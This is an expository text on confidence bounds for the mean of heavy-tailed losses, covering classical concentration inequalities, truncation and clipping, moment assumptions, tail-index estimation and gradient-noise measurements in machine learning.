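# Confidence bounds for the average of heavy-tailed losses by truncation

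## Averages, confidence widths and heavy tails

A confidence bound for an average is a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of n observations lies within a distance w of the true mean. In machine learning, the observations are usually a predictor's errors on test examples, and the bound limits how much the measured error can differ from the error on new data. When errors cannot exceed a known maximum, the theory is old and the bounds are narrow. Heavy-tailed errors are harder because a single rare observation can exceed the sum of all the others. The plain average then needs a much wider bound, and a common remedy is to reduce the largest values before averaging.

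### Loss, risk and empirical risk

The loss of a predictor on one example is a number that measures how wrong its prediction was. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) gives the usual choices: the zero-one loss (1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one), the squared difference and the absolute difference. An application may need a different loss, as in Seldin's example of a fire alarm. A needless call to the fire brigade costs 2,000 Danish kroner, a missed fire costs a house worth 3,000,000 kroner, and a correct prediction costs nothing.

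The risk, written μ, is the expected value of the loss over the distribution that examples come from. Nobody observes it. What anyone can compute is the empirical risk, the average of the losses X₁, …, Xₙ over a sample of n examples. Suppose ten test examples give the losses

0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.2, 0.7, 0.1.

They sum to 4.0, so the empirical risk is 0.40. This is the plain average, or empirical mean: nothing removed, every observation weighted equally.

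0.40 is a fair estimate of μ only if the ten examples are independent draws from the same distribution and the predictor was fixed before anyone looked at them. The second condition is easy to break. For example, a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest stored example, has zero empirical risk on its own training sample because each training point is its own closest neighbour, but its risk on new data is usually not zero. A bound that does not account for the choice of predictor applies only to a predictor chosen independently of the sample.

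### Failure probability and confidence width

How far from μ can 0.40 be? Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, pose the question as follows. Fix the sample size n and a failure probability δ, and look for the smallest w such that

P( |estimate − μ| > w ) ≤ δ.

That w is the confidence width. They prefer this criterion to the mean squared error because the expected error can differ greatly from the typical error when the estimate is not well concentrated. They also want a w that holds for the given n, not just as n tends to infinity. The central limit theorem guarantees Gaussian behaviour for any distribution with finite variance, but only in the limit with δ held fixed, so it gives no guarantee for a sample of 1,000 and a δ of one in a million.

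The probability in the definition is over the random draw of the sample, which affects the average but not the risk μ. With δ = 0.01, at most 1% of samples produce an estimate further than w from μ.

An estimate can fall above μ (an upper deviation) or below it (a lower deviation). A one-sided bound controls one of these using all of δ, while a two-sided bound uses δ/2 for each. When a bound depends on δ through L = ln(1/δ), covering both sides widens it only slightly, because ln(2/δ) replaces L. At δ = 0.01, this is an increase from 4.61 to 5.30.

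How fast w grows as δ shrinks matters a good deal, because comparing many predictors can call for a very small δ. Someone who compares 10,000 predictors on the same sample, and wants all 10,000 bounds to hold together with probability at least 0.99, can allow each bound a failure probability of 0.01/10,000, or one in a million.

### Markov, Chebyshev, Hoeffding and Bernstein

Four classical inequalities do nearly all the work.

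**Markov's inequality** holds for any random variable X that is never negative. For every t > 0,

P( X ≥ t ) ≤ E[X]/t.

Equivalently, X reaches E[X]/δ with probability at most δ. This is nearly useless when X is an average of losses, because the bound does not tighten as n grows. It is more useful when X is a well-chosen function of the losses.

**Chebyshev's inequality** is what comes out when one feeds in the squared distance from the mean. It requires a finite variance σ². The average of n independent observations has variance σ²/n, so with probability at least 1 − δ

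|average − μ| ≤ σ·√( 1/(nδ) ).

The width shrinks like 1/√n, as one would hope, but δ sits bare under the root.

**Hoeffding's inequality** is for losses with a known range. If every loss lies in [0, 1], then with probability at least 1 − δ

μ − average ≤ √( L/(2n) ),

and the same holds for the upper deviation. For losses in [0, b] the width is b times as large. Here δ appears only inside a logarithm.

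**Bernstein's inequality** combines a range with a second moment. If |X| ≤ B always and E[X²] ≤ s, then with probability at least 1 − δ

μ − average ≤ √( 2sL/n ) + BL/(3n),

again with a twin for the other side. Seldin states it with the variance in place of s and, in place of B, a bound on how far an observation can fall below its mean. Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, work with the second-moment form above, and it has a small advantage for variables of either sign. Subtracting the mean from a variable that ranges over [−B, B] can nearly double its largest size. The proof with the raw second moment never subtracts the mean, so B stays B. The price is that s is never smaller than the variance.

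To see the four side by side, take n = 1,000 losses in [0, 1] whose second moment is at most 0.05. The variance is then at most 0.05 as well. Markov drops out, since it gives no width that shrinks with n. The rest give:

| Inequality | What it requires | Width at δ = 0.01 | Width at δ = 0.000001 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev | finite variance | 0.071 | 7.07 | 100 times |
| Hoeffding | known range | 0.048 | 0.083 | 1.73 times |
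| Bernstein | known range and second moment | 0.023 | 0.042 | 1.82 times |

The Chebyshev row covers both sides at once and the other two rows cover one side, which changes little. Hoeffding's row is the benchmark for light tails. Moving from δ = 0.01 to δ = 0.000001 cubes δ, so L triples and the width grows by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. Chebyshev's width of 7.07 is worthless for a quantity that must lie in [0, 1]. The gap is wider in sample size. Reducing the width to 0.05 takes 922 observations at δ = 0.01 and 2,764 at δ = 0.000001 with Hoeffding's bound, compared with 2,000 and 20 million with Chebyshev's.

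Bernstein's bound improves on Hoeffding's when the second moment is small. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, point out that Hoeffding's width is the same for every predictor, while a variance-based width is narrower for predictors whose losses vary less. The variance is usually unknown, but they show that for losses in [0, 1] the sample variance can replace it, with ln(2/δ) instead of L and a somewhat larger second term. This bound still requires knowing the range of the losses.

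Bernstein's bound also depends on the range B. If s stays at 0.05 but B is 1,000 instead of 1, the bound's second term at δ = 0.01 rises from 0.0015 to 1.5 and far exceeds the first.

### Why heavy tails break these bounds

Hoeffding's and Bernstein's inequalities are both proved by Chernoff's method, which applies Markov's inequality to e^(λS), where S is the sum of the observations and λ > 0. Because the observations are independent, the expectation of e^(λS) is the product of n factors E[e^(λX)]. As a function of λ, E[e^(λX)] is the moment generating function of X. If it is finite and not too large, the probability of a big deviation falls exponentially in n. Solving for the width at a given δ turns that exponential into the logarithm L, which is the source of the advantages in the last two rows of the table.

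Suppose a loss X has the Pareto distribution P(X > x) = x^(−1.5) for x ≥ 1, a standard model for quantities such as insurance claims. Its mean is 3. The tail shrinks as a power of x, while e^(λx) grows faster than any power. With λ = 0.1, the factor e^(λx) is about 22,000 at x = 100, where the tail probability is one in a thousand. At x = 1,000 the factor has 44 digits, and the tail probability is still about three in 100,000. The expectation of e^(λX) is therefore infinite for every λ > 0, and Markov's inequality gives no useful bound. When losses are never negative, e^(−λX) is at most 1, so only the upper deviation loses its exponential bound.

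A single large loss can move the average far from the expected loss. If the last of the ten losses changes from 0.1 to 40.1, the empirical risk rises from 0.40 to 4.40, although the other nine losses are unchanged. In a sample of 1,000 from the Pareto distribution above, the largest loss is typically around 100 and adds 0.1 to the average, which is harmless. But about one sample in a thousand contains a loss above 10,000, which adds at least 10 to an average that should be near 3. About one sample in a million contains a loss above 1,000,000, which adds at least 1,000. When δ is as small as these probabilities, no proof can give the plain average a narrow interval, because the average does land that far from the expected loss that often.

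Even when losses have a finite maximum, a correct confidence bound can be too wide to use. Suppose the fire alarm misses a fire once in 10,000 examples and each miss costs 3,000,000 kroner. The misses then contribute 300 kroner to the risk. About nine in ten samples of 1,000 examples contain no missed fire, so their averages omit this contribution. A sample with one missed fire has 3,000 kroner added to its average instead. Hoeffding's inequality applies because no loss exceeds 3,000,000 kroner, but at δ = 0.01 it gives a width of 144,000 kroner.

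If the losses have finite variance, Chebyshev's inequality still applies, and Lugosi and Mendelson report that it is essentially the best bound available for the plain average. The Pareto loss does not have finite variance, so the inequality does not apply to it.

### Moments of order 1+ε

To say anything at all about a heavy-tailed loss, one has to assume something about its tail. The usual assumption is a finite moment of order 1+ε: for some ε with 0 < ε ≤ 1,

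E[ |X|^(1+ε) ] ≤ u.

This is a raw moment, measured from zero. The central moment E[ |X − μ|^(1+ε) ] is measured from the mean, and v denotes an upper bound on it. At ε = 1, the assumption is that the variance is finite. Smaller values of ε allow heavier tails, and a variable with a finite moment of one order has finite moments of every lower order.

For the Pareto loss, the moment of order p is 1.5/(1.5 − p) when p is below 1.5 and infinite otherwise. So the mean is 3, the moment of order 1.25 is 6, and the second moment is infinite. The sample average therefore converges to 3, even though the variance, which is the expected squared distance of a loss from the mean, is infinite. The variance computed from any sample is finite, but it keeps jumping upward with new record losses as n grows instead of settling.

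What does the assumption buy? Markov's inequality applied to |X|^(1+ε) gives

P( |X| > t ) ≤ u / t^(1+ε),

so that large losses are rare at a known rate. With ε = 0.25 and u = 6, a Pareto loss exceeds 10,000 with probability at most six in 100,000. The true figure is one in a million, so the bound is loose, but it holds for every distribution with the same u.

Notation for this assumption varies. Bubeck and colleagues use 1+ε. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, use 1+λ and require one bound to hold for every predictor under consideration. *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued $L_p$ Correlation $V_\alpha$* (2026) uses a central moment of order q between 1 and 2, where q corresponds to 1+ε. Under this weaker assumption, its bound on the expected gap between risk and empirical risk shrinks with sample size n as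 n^(−(1−1/q)), or equivalently n^(−ε/(1+ε)), instead of n^(−1/2). At ε = 1 the two rates agree, and four times the data halves the bound. At ε = 0.25 the exponent is −0.2, and halving the bound takes 32 times the data. With only a finite mean (ε = 0), no rate that is a power of n is guaranteed.

Some of this slowness is inherent in the problem. Devroye, Lerasle and colleagues (2015) prove in *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* that, when ε is below 1, no estimator can achieve widths of order n^(−1/2) across all distributions with a given moment of order 1+ε. Changing the estimator does, however, improve the dependence on δ.

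### Truncation, clipping and trimming

There are three common ways to tame large observations, and the literature mixes up their names.

Truncation at level B replaces every observation whose absolute value exceeds B with zero. Clipping replaces it with B, or with −B if it is negative. Trimming drops the k smallest and k largest of n observations, where k is a fixed share of n, and averages the remaining n − 2k. Statisticians call clipping winsorising, and most often use sample percentiles as the limits.

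When B = 1, truncating the ten losses with 40.1 in last place turns 40.1 into 0 and gives an average of 3.9/10 = 0.39. The divisor is still 10 because the truncated loss counts as a zero. Clipping turns 40.1 into 1 and gives 4.9/10 = 0.49. Trimming with k = 1 drops both the 0.1 and the 40.1 and gives 3.8/8 = 0.475.

When X is a loss, truncation oddly counts the predictor's worst mistakes as perfect predictions, since zero is usually the best possible loss. Clipping introduces less bias. For the Pareto loss with B = 100, truncation lowers the expected value from 3 to 2.7, while clipping lowers it to 2.8. A larger B reduces the bias of both methods. If B is fixed in advance, the altered observations are still independent and none exceeds B in size. Bernstein's inequality therefore applies to them directly, but a larger B increases its BL/(3n) term.

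Trimming is harder to analyse, because the cut-offs come from the sample and the surviving observations are no longer independent. In *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025) handle this by conditioning on the two cut-off values. The points in between then behave like independent draws from a bounded distribution, so Bernstein's inequality applies again. If k, the number of points trimmed from each end, is a fixed share of n, the trimmed mean of a lopsided loss converges to something other than the risk as n grows. For clean data they instead set k to ln(4/δ) rounded up, which at δ = 0.01 means dropping six points from each end whether n is 1,000 or 1,000,000.

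Papers use "truncated" for different operations, so a reader should check the formula for a "truncated mean" before using its bound. Bubeck and colleagues set large values to zero, which is truncation in the strict sense, with a threshold that rises with an observation's position in the sample. Mulumudi and colleagues call a class of functions truncated when they replace each value by the smaller of itself and B, which is clipping. Lugosi and Mendelson give "truncated mean" as another name for the trimmed mean, but the variant they analyse takes its cut-offs from one half of the data and clips the other half at them.

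## Choosing the moment assumption

A confidence bound for a heavy-tailed average depends on the order 1+ε of a finite moment and an upper bound u on that moment. Both have to come from outside the sample. If ε is too large or u is too small, the interval is narrow but can miss the true average far more often than δ allows, and often the problem can't be detected from the sample.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

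Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that no useful confidence interval for a mean is valid for every distribution with a finite mean. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, state the theorem for observations that may be unbounded in both directions. If a procedure's interval contains the mean with probability at least 1 − δ for every distribution, then under every distribution it also contains any given number y with probability at least 1 − δ, however far y is from the mean, so its expected length is infinite.

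The proof moves a tiny amount of probability to a very large value. Suppose the losses have mean 0.40, with n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, and we replace one loss in ten million, on average, by a value near ten billion. The mean jumps to 1,000, but only about one sample in 10,000 contains the new value. The interval must contain 1,000 at least 99% of the time under the new distribution, so it contains 1,000 at least 98.99% of the time under the old one, whose mean is 0.40. Using ever rarer and larger values raises the 98.99% to 99%, and the same argument works for any number in place of 1,000.

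Losses are usually non-negative, which allows a lower confidence bound on the risk μ. By Markov's inequality, the average reaches μ/δ with probability at most δ, so the risk exceeds δ times the average with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound is crude, and Van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Robust Mean Estimation for Optimization*, construct sharper ones for non-negative variables, also without a moment assumption. But a learner usually wants an upper bound on the risk, which remains impossible without such an assumption.

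A two-point example from *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) shows why an assumption such as a moment bound is needed. Suppose the loss is m/q with probability q = 0.000693 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is m. About half of all samples of 1,000 are all zeros, because (1 − q)^1000 ≈ 0.5. An upper bound that fails on at most 1% of samples must therefore be at least m when all 1,000 losses are zero. Since m could be any positive number, no finite bound works for every m.

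Every one of these two-point losses is bounded, so all its moments are finite. Assuming a finite variance without bounding it therefore rules none of them out. If we instead assume E[X^1.5] ≤ 7, the example must satisfy q(m/q)^1.5 ≤ 7, so m must be below 0.33. With a million observations, the same calculation puts m below 0.033. *Can we have it all?* (2025) relies on moment restrictions for the same reason, and obtains intervals with finite-sample guarantees for distributions with unbounded support.

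### Choosing the order

Another example is a Pareto loss X with scale 1 and tail index 1.75, so that P(X > x) = x^(−1.75) for x ≥ 1. Its tail is slightly lighter than that of the earlier Pareto loss, which had tail index 1.5. It can be simulated as U^(−1/1.75), where U is uniform between 0 and 1. *Bias-Variance Trade-off for Clipped Stochastic First-Order Methods* (2025) generates its noise this way, with a random sign attached.

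The density is 1.75·x^(−2.75), which gives the earlier moment formula with 1.75 in place of 1.5:

E[X^p] = ∫₁^∞ x^p · 1.75·x^(−2.75) dx = 1.75/(1.75 − p) for p < 1.75.

The mean is 2.33 and the variance is infinite. Setting p = 1+ε gives E[X^(1+ε)] = 1.75/(0.75 − ε). The last two columns of the table give Markov's bound on the tail, u/x^(1+ε).

| ε | Smallest valid u | Bound on P(X > 100), per thousand | Bound on P(X > 10,000), per million |
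|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.9 | 9.8 | 24.5 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.6 | 11.7 | 7.4 | 4.6 |
| 0.7 | 35 | 13.9 | 5.5 |

The true probabilities are 0.32 per thousand and 0.1 per million. A larger ε makes the bound fall faster in x, but u grows without limit as ε approaches 0.75. The best ε for a given x is 0.75 − 1/ln x, which is 0.53 at x = 100 and 0.64 at x = 10,000. The confidence width involves a similar trade-off, and the best ε for it grows with the sample size. An ε that is too small makes the confidence width larger than necessary, while any ε of 0.75 or more makes the guarantee false for this loss.

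The choice of loss function also affects which moment assumption holds. Suppose a predictor's errors e have tail index 3.5, so their variance is finite. The squared loss has half that tail index because P(e² > x) = P(|e| > √x) = x^(−1.75), which is the Pareto loss above. On the same errors, the absolute loss would allow ε = 1.

### Raw and central moments

The bound u applies to a raw moment, which depends on where zero lies. Adding 10 to every Pareto loss raises the mean to 12.33 and leaves it exactly as hard to estimate, but at ε = 0.5 the raw moment rises from 7 to 46. Adding 100 instead raises the raw moment above 1,000. The central moment is about 5.0 for the original losses and after either shift.

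Truncation has this weakness too. Bubeck and colleagues point out that the truncated mean cuts losses around zero, which is a quite arbitrary centre, whereas the error of the median of means depends on v. The simple fix is to subtract a constant from every loss before truncating, then add it back to the truncated mean. The constant has to be chosen in advance, for instance from older data, and u then bounds the moment of the shifted losses.

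Converting one bound to the other is awkward. Minkowski's inequality gives

u^(1/(1+ε)) ≤ v^(1/(1+ε)) + |μ|,

if u and v stand for the exact moments. A bound on the central moment therefore yields one on the raw moment only for someone who can already bound μ. In the other direction v ≤ 2^(1+ε)·u always holds, but loosely: for the unshifted Pareto loss at ε = 0.5 it gives 19.8 where the true value is 5.0.

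### Where a bound u can come from

Sometimes there is a trustworthy model of the tail. If long experience with insurance claims, say, supports P(|X| > t) ≤ C·t^(−a) for every t > 0, then integrating the tail gives

u = C^((1+ε)/a) · a/(a − 1 − ε) whenever 1+ε < a.

With C = 1, a = 1.75 and ε = 0.5 this is the 7 of the table. Doubling C raises it to 12.7.

A known cap on the losses is a safer basis for choosing u. When no loss can exceed M, u = M^(1+ε) is always valid. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite sample nonparametric inference and large sample efficiency*, avoid the impossibility theorem by restricting attention to distributions on a known bounded range. But a cap alone can give a huge u, such as 5.2 billion at ε = 0.5 for the fire alarm, where a missed fire costs 3,000,000 kroner. If fire records also show that misses cannot occur more than once in 10,000 examples, the misses contribute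 at most 520,000 to u, and needless calls at 2,000 kroner each add at most about 89,000. Most of this improvement comes from the claim about frequency, so that claim needs its own justification.

A bound on a higher moment also gives a valid u. If E|X|^q ≤ s for some q above 1+ε, we can take u = s^((1+ε)/q) by Jensen's inequality. For example, if the second moment is at most 24, the moment of order 1.5 is at most about 10.8.

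The sample average of |X|^(1+ε) is a poor choice for u because the moment it estimates is harder to estimate than the risk itself. For the Pareto loss at ε = 0.5, the variable X^1.5 has tail index 1.75/1.5 = 1.17, which is close to 1, where the mean becomes infinite. In 37% of samples of 1,000 losses, no loss exceeds 52. The computed moment averages 4.4 in those samples, although the true value is 7. In the corresponding 37% of samples of a million losses, it still averages only 6.0.

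A confidence interval for the moment does not help either, because |X|^(1+ε) is non-negative and its mean has no useful upper confidence bound without a further assumption. A bound on a still higher moment would need the same justification. Van Parys and Zwart likewise conclude that truncation schemes need quantitative information about higher moments to have guarantees. Some estimators can be computed without u, but the widths of their intervals still depend on an unknown moment.

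### Estimating the tail index

Data can at least suggest a plausible ε. The standard tool is Hill's estimator, which uses only the k+1 largest losses. Suppose the five largest are 35, 18, 13, 12 and 10. Divide the first four by the fifth, take natural logarithms and average them:

(1.25 + 0.59 + 0.26 + 0.18)/4 = 0.57.

The reciprocal, 1.75, is the estimated tail index. If the largest loss had been 350 instead of 35, the estimate would have been 0.87, which would imply an infinite mean.

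Four ratios are too few to estimate the tail index reliably. If the tail is exactly Pareto above the threshold, the standard error of the estimate is about the index divided by √k. At an index of 1.75 and k = 100 this is 0.175, so an interval of two standard errors either side runs from 1.40 to 2.10. This interval includes values both above and below 2, and the variance is finite only above 2, so even a hundred extreme losses are too few to determine whether the variance is finite.

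Using more losses reduces the noise but includes parts of the distribution where the Pareto shape may not hold. The usual theory assumes P(X > x) = L(x)·x^(−ρ), where L varies so slowly that L(ax)/L(x) tends to 1 as x grows, for every a > 0. The index ρ describes only the tail's limiting behavior, and L can distort the tail over any range a sample covers.

A loss with P(X > x) = e^(−√x) has a tail that eventually falls faster than any power of x, so every moment E[X^p] is finite. The mean is 2 and the second moment is 24. In a large sample, Hill's estimator gives about 1.5 when applied to the top 10% of losses, which wrongly suggests an infinite variance. Applied to the top 1%, it gives 2.7. An estimate that keeps rising with the threshold is a reason to doubt the power law. Even a stable and correct estimate gives only a range for ε and does not determine u, which also depends on the scale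 of the losses.

### Infinite variance and merely large moments

The term "heavy-tailed" is used for both kinds of loss. *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping* (2026) uses it when a moment of some order between 1 and 2 is finite and the variance may be infinite. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it for tails below 2·exp(−(t/K)^θ) with θ < 1. The loss with tail e^(−√x) is of the second kind. Chernoff's method fails for this loss, but the moment assumption holds with ε = 1 and u = 24.

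With a high cap and a modest sample, assuming a finite moment of order 1.5 (ε = 0.5) can give a narrower interval than assuming a finite variance, even when the variance is finite. For example, the second moment of the Pareto loss clipped at M is 8·M^(1/4) − 7, which grows with M, from 73 at M = 10,000 to 793 at M = 100 million. The moment of order 1.5 stays below 7 for every M.

### Measurements in machine learning

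Much of the recent evidence concerns gradients, the derivatives of the loss that training uses to update a model. A minibatch gradient is an average over a small random group of examples, and its noise is the difference between that average and the average over all the examples.

Zhang and Lin (2026), in *Tight Complexity of Muon under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, measured this noise at saved checkpoints. For a small image classifier, they split 50,000 training images into 100 minibatches and repeated the measurement on 20 independently trained models. The estimated tail indices were between about 1.12 and 1.25. For a language model with 287 million parameters, they used 32 minibatches of 256 text sequences at eight checkpoints. The attention matrices had indices near 2, the value for Gaussian noise. The MLP-down matrices, which are in the feed-forward layers, had indices between about 1.18 and 1.27.

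Zhang and Lin call those numbers descriptive estimates, and there is good reason to treat them with caution. If they described a loss, ε would have to stay below about 0.2 for the classifier. The estimator, which Simsekli and colleagues had used in 2019, pools the coordinates of the noise, sums them in blocks of K and compares the typical size of a block sum with that of a single coordinate. For independent draws from a stable law with index a, the block sum is typically K^(1/a) times as large as a single draw, and solving for a gives the estimate.

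Gradient coordinates are not independent, and positive correlation also makes block sums large. Suppose the coordinates are exactly Gaussian and each pair in a block of 1,000 has a correlation of 0.1. The block sum is then typically about 318 times as large as a single coordinate, and the estimator returns ln 1,000/ln 318 = 1.20. A pooled index estimate of 1.2 can therefore come from heavy tails, mild correlation or both.

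Other recent measurements leave the question open too:

- *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) compares gradient noise in a small language model with a Gaussian, using quantile plots of randomly chosen coordinates. The extremes are larger than Gaussian ones. That rules out a Gaussian but is compatible with a finite variance.
- *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures gradient errors while fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a language model, on 1,239 minibatches of four examples. At five checkpoints the histograms resemble samples from a fitted model whose second moment is infinite. The fit gives extra weight to the histogram's peak, however, and the peak has almost no bearing on whether the second moment is finite.

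Theory also gives a reason to expect power laws. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) rejects the common belief that training noise is Gaussian and cites the Kesten mechanism, in which repeated multiplication by random factors produces a power-law tail. This makes heavy-tailed gradients plausible but does not determine ε or u for any particular model.

Gradient measurements are also weak evidence about the tails of the losses. With the absolute loss |y − wx|, the derivative with respect to w is at most |x| in absolute value. If x is bounded and y is heavy-tailed, the gradient is bounded but the loss is as heavy-tailed as y. Bounding the risk therefore requires studying the losses themselves.

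Part of the disagreement is about which distribution's variance is meant. Oowada and Iiduka (2026), in *On the Convergence of Vanilla Adam under Heavy-Tailed Noise and Index Sampling*, observe that sampling from a fixed, finite dataset cannot produce infinite variance, because there are only finitely many values to draw. But in their example, where the data follow a Student t distribution with between 1 and 2 degrees of freedom, the variance of the gradient noise within the dataset diverges as the dataset grows, while moments of order below the degrees of freedom stay bounded.

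They also show that the variance within a dataset of N examples is at most N^(2/p − 1) times the 2/p power of the moment of order p. For p = 1.5, the first factor is 37 at N = 50,000 and 10,000 at N = 10¹². The variance when training on a fixed dataset is therefore finite but may be very large. A confidence bound for the risk concerns the distribution that the examples came from, so the finite variance of a dataset does not justify assuming ε = 1.

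## The plain average and the width it needs

Anyone can compute the plain average without knowing ε, v or δ. Those numbers affect only the width of the interval around it. Suppose the observations are independent draws with mean μ, and E|X − μ|^(1+ε) ≤ v. Lemma 3 of Bubeck and colleagues then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average − μ ≤ ( 3v/(δn^ε) )^(1/(1+ε)).

The width shrinks with n at the familiar rate n^(−ε/(1+ε)). The problem is that it grows as a power of 1/δ rather than logarithmically. With v = 1, n = 10,000 and ε = 0.5, the width is 2.08 at δ = 0.01 and 965 at δ = 0.000001.

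### Deriving the bound

Choose a deviation η and a level a, and let Y equal X − μ when |X − μ| ≤ a and 0 otherwise. If no observation lies further than a from the mean, the average of the Y's is exactly the average minus μ. Therefore

P( average − μ > η ) ≤ P( some |X − μ| > a ) + P( average of the Y's > η ).

Markov's inequality applied to |X − μ|^(1+ε) bounds the first probability. A single observation lies more than a from the mean with probability at most v/a^(1+ε), so the probability that at least one of n observations does is at most nv/a^(1+ε).

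For the second, apply Markov's inequality to the square of the average of the Y's. This is Chebyshev's argument, except that Y need not have mean zero. The expected square is at most E[Y²]/n + (E[Y])², and both pieces are easy to control:

- Because |Y| never exceeds a, Y² is at most |Y|^(1+ε)·a^(1−ε), which gives E[Y²] ≤ v·a^(1−ε).
- X − μ has mean zero, so E[Y] is minus the expected value of what the truncation removed. Beyond a, |x| is at most |x|^(1+ε)/a^ε, so |E[Y]| ≤ v/a^ε.

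Putting the pieces together,

P( average − μ > η ) ≤ nv/a^(1+ε) + v·a^(1−ε)/(nη²) + v²/(η²a^(2ε)).

A single observation nη above the mean raises the average by η on its own, so we take a = nη as the dividing line. With r = v/(n^ε·η^(1+ε)), the three terms become r, r and r². If r ≥ 1, the bound is trivial. Otherwise r² ≤ r, and the total is at most 3r. Setting 3r = δ and solving for η gives the width in the lemma.

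The level a appears only in this proof, and the average itself still includes every observation. At the final width,

a = nη = ( 3vn/δ )^(1/(1+ε)),

which is about 20,800 in the example at δ = 0.01, and 9.7 million at δ = 0.000001. The level has to rise as δ falls, because the proof has to make an observation beyond a rarer than δ.

The lemma covers only the upper deviation, but its proof doesn't depend on the deviation's sign, so the same width covers both sides with a total failure probability of δ. Replacing 2r + r² with 3r also makes the width larger than necessary when δ is small. Solving 2r + r² = δ directly reduces the width at δ = 0.01 from 2.08 to 1.59.

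### A truncation level that ignores δ

A more obvious proof truncates at B = (un)^(1/(1+ε)), where u bounds the raw moment. This choice makes the truncation bias u/B^ε equal to the bound √(u·B^(1−ε)/n) on the standard deviation of the truncated average, so it is sensible for the typical error, but it is a bad choice for a high-probability bound on the plain average.

For a variable with mean zero and u = v = 1, again with n = 10,000 and ε = 0.5, B is 464. The average is the sum of a part from values up to B and a part from the excess, meaning the values beyond B. With failure probability δ/2 = 0.005, Bernstein's inequality keeps the first part within 0.23 of its expected value. The truncation bias adds at most 0.05, so the bound is narrow before the excess is counted.

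The excess makes the width much larger. The union bound gives no information at this level, since nu/B^(1+ε) is exactly 1. We can still apply Markov's inequality to the average size of the excess, whose expected value is at most u/B^ε = 0.046. Dividing by 0.005 gives 9.3, and the total width is about 9.6 instead of 2.08. At δ = 0.000001 the same argument gives about 93,000 instead of 965.

In general, this approach gives a width proportional to 1/δ, whereas Lemma 3 gives one proportional to (1/δ)^(1/(1+ε)). Markov's inequality uses only the first moment of the excess, so assuming a finite moment of order 1+ε rather than 1 does not improve the dependence on δ.

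### The von Bahr–Esseen inequality

It is possible to avoid truncation altogether by bounding the moment of the sum. Von Bahr and Esseen (1965), in *Inequalities for the rth Absolute Moment of a Sum of Random Variables*, proved the inequality that makes this work. In the form that *Bounds on the sums of independent random variables in symmetric spaces* (1991) gives, independent variables Z₁, …, Zₙ with mean zero satisfy

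E|Z₁ + … + Zₙ|^p ≤ (2 − 1/n)·( E|Z₁|^p + … + E|Zₙ|^p ) for 1 ≤ p ≤ 2.

When p = 2, the variances of independent variables add, so the constant could be 1. The inequality replaces that addition rule for p below 2.

Set p = 1+ε and Z = X − μ. The right-hand side is then at most 2nv. Markov's inequality applied to the sum raised to the power 1+ε gives

P( |average − μ| > η ) ≤ 2nv/(nη)^(1+ε) = 2v/(n^ε·η^(1+ε)),

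and the width is ( 2v/(δn^ε) )^(1/(1+ε)). The 3 has become a 2, for both sides at once and for every δ. At ε = 0.5 this makes the interval 24% narrower.

A constant that depends on ε does better still, and its proof takes only a few lines. For any numbers x and y, and p between 1 and 2,

|x + y|^p ≤ |x|^p + p·sign(x)·|x|^(p−1)·y + 2^(2−p)·|y|^p.

The first two terms on the right are the tangent-line approximation to |x + y|^p. The last term bounds the error, because the slope of |x|^p changes by at most p·2^(2−p)·|y|^(p−1) over a distance |y|. If x is the sum of the first few deviations and y is the next one, then x and y are independent and y has mean zero, so the middle term has expectation zero. Each new observation adds at most 2^(2−p)·v to the moment of the sum, so after n observations that moment is at most 2^(1−ε)·nv.

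The constant is now 2^(1−ε), or 1.41 at ε = 0.5. At ε = 1 it is 1, and the bound is Chebyshev's inequality, whereas Lemma 3 gives an interval √3 times as wide. Von Bahr and Esseen already noted that the constant can depend on p so that it tends to 1 as p approaches 2. *Best possible bounds of the von Bahr–Esseen type* (2010) finds optimal constants.

*Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued L_p Correlation V_α* (Momeni Hamaneh, Mojahedian and Yassaee, 2026) uses the inequality to bound the expected gap between risk and empirical risk. The factor 2^(1/q) in that bound, where q = 1+ε, is the qth root of the inequality's constant 2. At q = 1.5, the smaller constant would reduce this factor from 1.59 to 1.26.

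### A single spike

Bubeck and colleagues show that no better proof could remove the power of 1/δ. They use a variable that equals 1/γ with probability γ^(1+ε) and 0 otherwise, so its raw moment of order 1+ε is exactly 1 and its mean is γ^ε. They choose γ = 1/(2nη), which makes the nonzero value 2nη. If this value occurs even once in the sample, the average is at least 2η.

For n = 10,000, ε = 0.5 and η = 1, the variable is 20,000 with probability 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ and otherwise 0. Its mean is 0.007. About 0.35% of samples contain a spike, and their average is about 2 instead of 0.007. Lemma 3 gives an upper limit of 3% for the probability of a deviation above 1, so the limit is within a factor of nine of the truth. (Bubeck and colleagues state that the central moment is at most 1. It is actually about 1.0006 here, which makes no practical difference.)

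The factor of nine comes mostly from using a larger spike than necessary. A value of 10,100 is enough to raise the average more than 1 above the mean, and it can occur with probability 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ under the same moment condition. The average then deviates from the mean by more than 1 in 0.98% of samples, while the bound with constant √2 allows 1.41%, so the bound can't be tightened much further.

The same construction works for any δ. The table gives the three widths for v = 1, n = 10,000 and ε = 0.5. The last column is the deviation that the average of a suitable two-point variable reaches with probability δ, so no bound that holds for all distributions with this v can be noticeably narrower.

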